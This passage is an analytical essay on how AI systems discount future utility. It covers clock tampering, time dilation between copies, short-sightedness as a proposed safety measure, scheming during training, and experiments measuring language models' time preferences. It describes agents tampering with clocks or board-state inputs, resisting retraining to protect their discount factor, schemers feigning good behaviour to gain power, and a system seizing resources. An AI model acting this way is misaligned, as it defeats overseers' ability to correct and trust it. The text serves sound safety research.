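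An exponential agent doesn't need the date to compare two payoffs, so a clock that shows the wrong date does no harm. A clock that runs at half speed does change how the agent discounts, because a factor of 0.9 per clock day becomes about 0.949 per real day. An agent with an anchored hyperbola is vulnerable to both faults. If someone reset its clock from 99 periods after the anchoring date to zero, its factor for the next period would fall from 0.990 to 0.5.

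Whether the agent would tamper with the clock depends on whether its utility function discounts by the clock's reading or by real time. If the function discounts by the reading, 100 units due in thirty days are worth about 4.2, but stopping the clock would raise their value to 100. If the function discounts by real time and the agent uses the clock only as evidence, stopping the clock would lead the agent to make worse decisions, so a realistic agent would protect the clock.

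Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem about realistic agents covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that the function receives, so it does not rule out the first kind of tampering. Their realistic chess program would not give itself a utility function that is always satisfied, but it might still alter the program that reports the state of the board.

### Time dilation and copies that run at different speeds

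Even perfect clocks can disagree, because under relativity less time passes for a fast traveller, or for someone near a very massive object, than for an observer elsewhere. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AI system whose weights depend on elapsed time might exploit this. If an earlier self had partly bound it to old preferences, it could travel near the speed of light or approach a black hole to change how much time had passed for it. It might also avoid such a journey for the same reason. The earlier self would have to anticipate these countermeasures when designing the constraint.

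They also imagine a system that sends a copy of itself to explore another solar system. If the copy travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light and returns after ten years on the original's clock, only six years have passed on the copy's clock. The table compares the two systems on the day the copy returns, first with hyperbolic weights anchored to the day of departure and then with a constant discount factor of 0.9 a year.

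| | Years since departure | Anchored hyperbola: factor for the next year | Constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.917 | 0.9 |
| Copy | 6 | 0.875 | 0.9 |

If an anchored original and its copy must choose between 10 units now and 11.2 in a year, the original values the later payoff at about 10.27 and wants to wait, while the copy values it at 9.8 and wants the 10 now. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 a year, both value it at 10.08 and wait. A constant rate therefore lets copies agree when they meet again, even if they have aged differently.

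A system that discounts by its own elapsed time has a reason to travel fast, because less time passes for it before a reward arrives. Suppose it will receive 100 units in ten years by the clock at home, and it multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each year it experiences. If it stays home, the reward is worth about 34.9 units to it now. If it makes a journey during which only six years pass for it, the reward is worth about 53.1. Sleep has the same effect on an agent that discounts by its steps, because the agent takes fewer steps before the reward arrives.

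Miller and Yampolskiy list the lack of an absolute clock among the reasons an AI system might leave inconsistent preferences unchanged. This obstacle seems smaller than they suggest, because the agent doesn't need an absolute clock. It can tie its discount weights to a particular clock, such as one on Earth, and calculate that clock's reading from its own speed and route. It also needs a rule for assigning Earth dates to distant events. Physics permits several such rules, and the agent can stay consistent with any of them if it never switches.

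Copies of an agent can discount the future at different daily rates if they run on different computers, even in the same room. Suppose two copies each store a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but one takes ten steps a day and the other takes a thousand. The slow copy values a unit of utility tomorrow at about 0.904, and the fast copy values it at about 0.00004. If they make decisions jointly, they will face the same problem as the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha. To give both copies a daily factor of 0.9, their maker would have to store about 0.9895 in the slow one and 0.99989 in the fast one.

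### Making an AI system short-sighted on purpose

Some people have proposed using time preference as a safety measure. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* starts from the idea that deception takes time. An AI system has to think of a deceptive plan, start it, and wait for the benefits. Meanwhile, it gives up utility it could have gained by behaving well. The post imagines an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions, whose utility is always zero after a certain date. If the benefits of deception would arrive only after that date, the oracle has no reason to deceive. It might also reveal other systems' long-term plans to its makers, since it has no use for such plans.

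A cut-off on a fixed date is a date-based schedule, so it is stable. But once the date has passed, the oracle is indifferent to everything, including whether its answers are true. Designers who want to use it for years might prefer a cut-off that moves with the present, but that would not be stable. The discussion under the LessWrong post *against discount rates* describes an agent that gives full weight to the next year, half weight to the following 99 years, and none to anything later. If it can modify itself, it will turn these limits into fixed dates, counted from the day of the change. An agent with a moving cut-off of one week would do the same, and a week later it would be indifferent to everything.

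A steep constant rate avoids both problems, because the agent discounts in the same way every day and has no reason to change how it discounts. Suppose an AI system would get 10^30 units of utility from seizing control of the world's resources and 1 unit from doing its job, and it can't do both. Halving 10^30 about a hundred times reduces it to 1. The table shows how soon the larger payoff would have to arrive for the system to prefer it to 1 unit now.

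| Time in which utility loses half its weight | Longest delay at which 10^30 units are worth more than 1 unit now |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 100 seconds |
| 1 hour | about 4 days |
| 1 day | about 100 days |
| 1 year | about 100 years |

The exponential shape matters here. Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in seconds, also fall by half in the first second, but they would make 10^30 units a year away worth about 3 × 10^22 units now. A system with these weights would therefore readily pursue a plan that took a year. If it anchored its curve to a fixed starting time, it would also become more patient as time passed.

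With a constant discount rate, the system's short-sightedness is part of its preferences, so designers would not have to rely on a restriction that the system was trying to remove.

A stable system can still be unsafe. Exponential weights never reach zero, so if the system gives up nothing by starting a long plan, even a very small present value is a reason to start it. The estimate of 10^30 may also be too low. If the system assigns a one-in-a-million probability to gaining 10^60 units, the longest delay rises from about 100 halvings to about 179.

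Harmful plans may also pay off quickly. Suppose utility loses half its weight every hour, but the system can double its resources every half-hour. Each hour of growth then doubles the present value of what it can eventually collect. As long as this growth can continue, the system does better by acquiring more resources than by using them. If growth could continue forever, there would be no best plan, and the discount factor would not be stable.

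A short-sighted system may also do harm through neglect. It would not plan to seize power a year from now, but it might use up resources that people will need next month.

Discounting also depends on how the system measures time. If utility loses half its weight with each of the system's own steps, a plan that takes twenty steps and a year of sleep reduces a payoff only by a factor of about a million, because the sleep adds no steps. Such a system could therefore pursue a payoff of 10^30 units over any number of years.

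A system that discounts steeply has little reason to prevent changes to its discount rate that are far in the future. Suppose a system with a discount factor of δ = 0.5 per day will choose between 10 units immediately and 12 units three days later. Changing its factor to 0.99 just before the choice would lose it 8.5 units, judged by its original factor. If the change and the choice were thirty days away, the system would now value that loss at less than a hundred-millionth of a unit. A system with δ = 0.9 would value its loss from the same delayed change at about 0.05 units.

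A tiny immediate reward could therefore be enough to get the short-sighted system to agree to become patient next month. The system might also build a patient successor or assistant if doing so brought a small immediate gain. This is an advantage for designers who plan to raise the discount factor later, because they could schedule the change thirty days ahead and the system would have almost no reason to resist.

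### The discount used in training

The agents discussed so far use a discount factor to evaluate their plans, but many AI systems have no such number. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts a system so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The program often uses a discount factor, usually written γ, to give later rewards less weight. The finished system need not contain or use this factor.

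Training with γ = 0.9 does not guarantee a system with δ = 0.9. Suppose training repeatedly offers a choice between 10 units of reward now and 12 in three steps. With γ = 0.9, it reinforces taking the 10. A system with any constant factor below about 0.941 would make that choice. So would a system that always takes the earliest reward, or one that has a different goal but has learned which option training reinforces. More varied choices would rule out some of these possibilities, but only for situations similar to those in training.

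In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the span of time over which training puts pressure on a system to do well. The system's own goals may extend further. Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it behaves well in training as a way to gain power for goals that reach beyond the episode. During training, a schemer could collect the same rewards as a system that cares only about the present episode, so a short training horizon does not by itself produce a short-sighted system.

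The argument for stability applies to whatever preferences the finished system has. If training with γ = 0.5 produced a realistic agent with δ = 0.99, that agent would have a reason to protect its factor of 0.99 and to resist further training that would lower it, even if its designers had intended 0.5.

### What language models say about waiting

Designers can't look up a language model's discount factor, so researchers have tried to infer it from the model's choices, much as psychologists do with people. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, describes an experiment in which models chose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from half to thirty times as large after 1 to 60 months. From these choices, the researchers estimated the amount at each delay that each model treated as equal to $1,000 immediately.

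The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fit a hyperbolic discount curve closely and an exponential one poorly. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so this trend describes only the models that remained.

*EconEvals* (2025) reports a different test, in which sixteen models chose on behalf of a user between $100 immediately and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question twenty times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They then found the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices and calculated a reliability score, which is 1 if the choices fit that rate perfectly. The table shows six of the models.

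| Model | Implied annual interest rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 |

Newer models tended to be more reliable. The researchers also tested six models using 36 different names for the user. The names had no significant effect on the implied rate, and almost all the variation came from differences between the models.

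These results fit a constant rate better than Mazeika and colleagues' do. A single rate describes GPT-5's choices almost perfectly over delays from a month to five years, and describes GPT-4o's fairly well. Differences between the tests could explain this. Mazeika and colleagues offered up to thirty times the immediate amount, while *EconEvals* offered at most 2.5 times ($250 later instead of $100 now). A model may also choose differently for a user than for itself.

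Neither test isolates how much a model cares about later utility, because the choices are about money. A model that advises a user to wait for a return of 5 per cent may be giving ordinary financial advice. *EconEvals* told fifteen models which interest rate the user wanted. Fourteen followed it with at least 95 per cent accuracy, and the other with 94 per cent. The models can therefore apply a rate they are given, whether or not they have one of their own.

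Smaller models give less orderly answers. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones of about $25, $55 or $85. A model that discounts in the usual way should be more likely to choose the later payment as the extra money increases, and less likely as the delay gets longer. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not follow this pattern.

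Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices about money, language models had hyperbolic k values below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. A payment of $100 in a hundred days is worth about $67 now at a k of 0.005, and about $43 at 0.013.

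The model looked patient on this questionnaire, but it failed a simpler test of planning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and told it the money had to arrive by a deadline one to five years away. Only the first option could meet the deadline, yet the model chose the larger sum about half the time. Its answers depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 29 other models they tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. A realistic agent must predict what a more patient successor would do, and a model that ignores a deadline in this way can't do that reliably.

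Prompts can also change how patient a model appears. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, compared several models' choices under instructions that emphasised either the present or the future. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the instructions emphasised the future. If a few sentences can shift a model's choices, those choices may reflect the role it has adopted more than a lasting preference.

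Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed their model's time preference by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity as it ran. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, though stronger interventions made the model's writing worse. The researchers chose the modification themselves and did not ask the model to judge it beforehand.

### Whether these tests measure stability

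All of these studies measured stated choices. Even if GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve reflects a real preference, it does not show that GPT-4o would change its mind or want to rewrite itself. The model answered every question as if on the same day, so its discount weights could depend either on the delay from the present or on calendar dates. Halevy had to question his students in two different weeks to distinguish between these possibilities.

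Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* comes closer to self-modification, though it did not concern discounting. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which the model's preference had reversed, and measured how the model rated that future. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to reversals of their firmest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say that this does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The result also does not show why a model rates a reversal poorly. A realistic agent objects because of what its successor would do, but a model could give the same ratings because it was trained on many stories in which people fear losing their values.

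To test whether a model's discounting is stable, researchers would need at least two decision dates and a change that takes effect. On Monday, they could ask a model to choose between 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. They could then offer, for a price, to alter the instructions or the network that will make Tuesday's choice, and explain what each alteration would do. A hyperbolic agent that judged changes realistically would pay up to 2 units for a successor that waits for the 30, while an exponential agent would pay nothing. None of these studies included such an offer.
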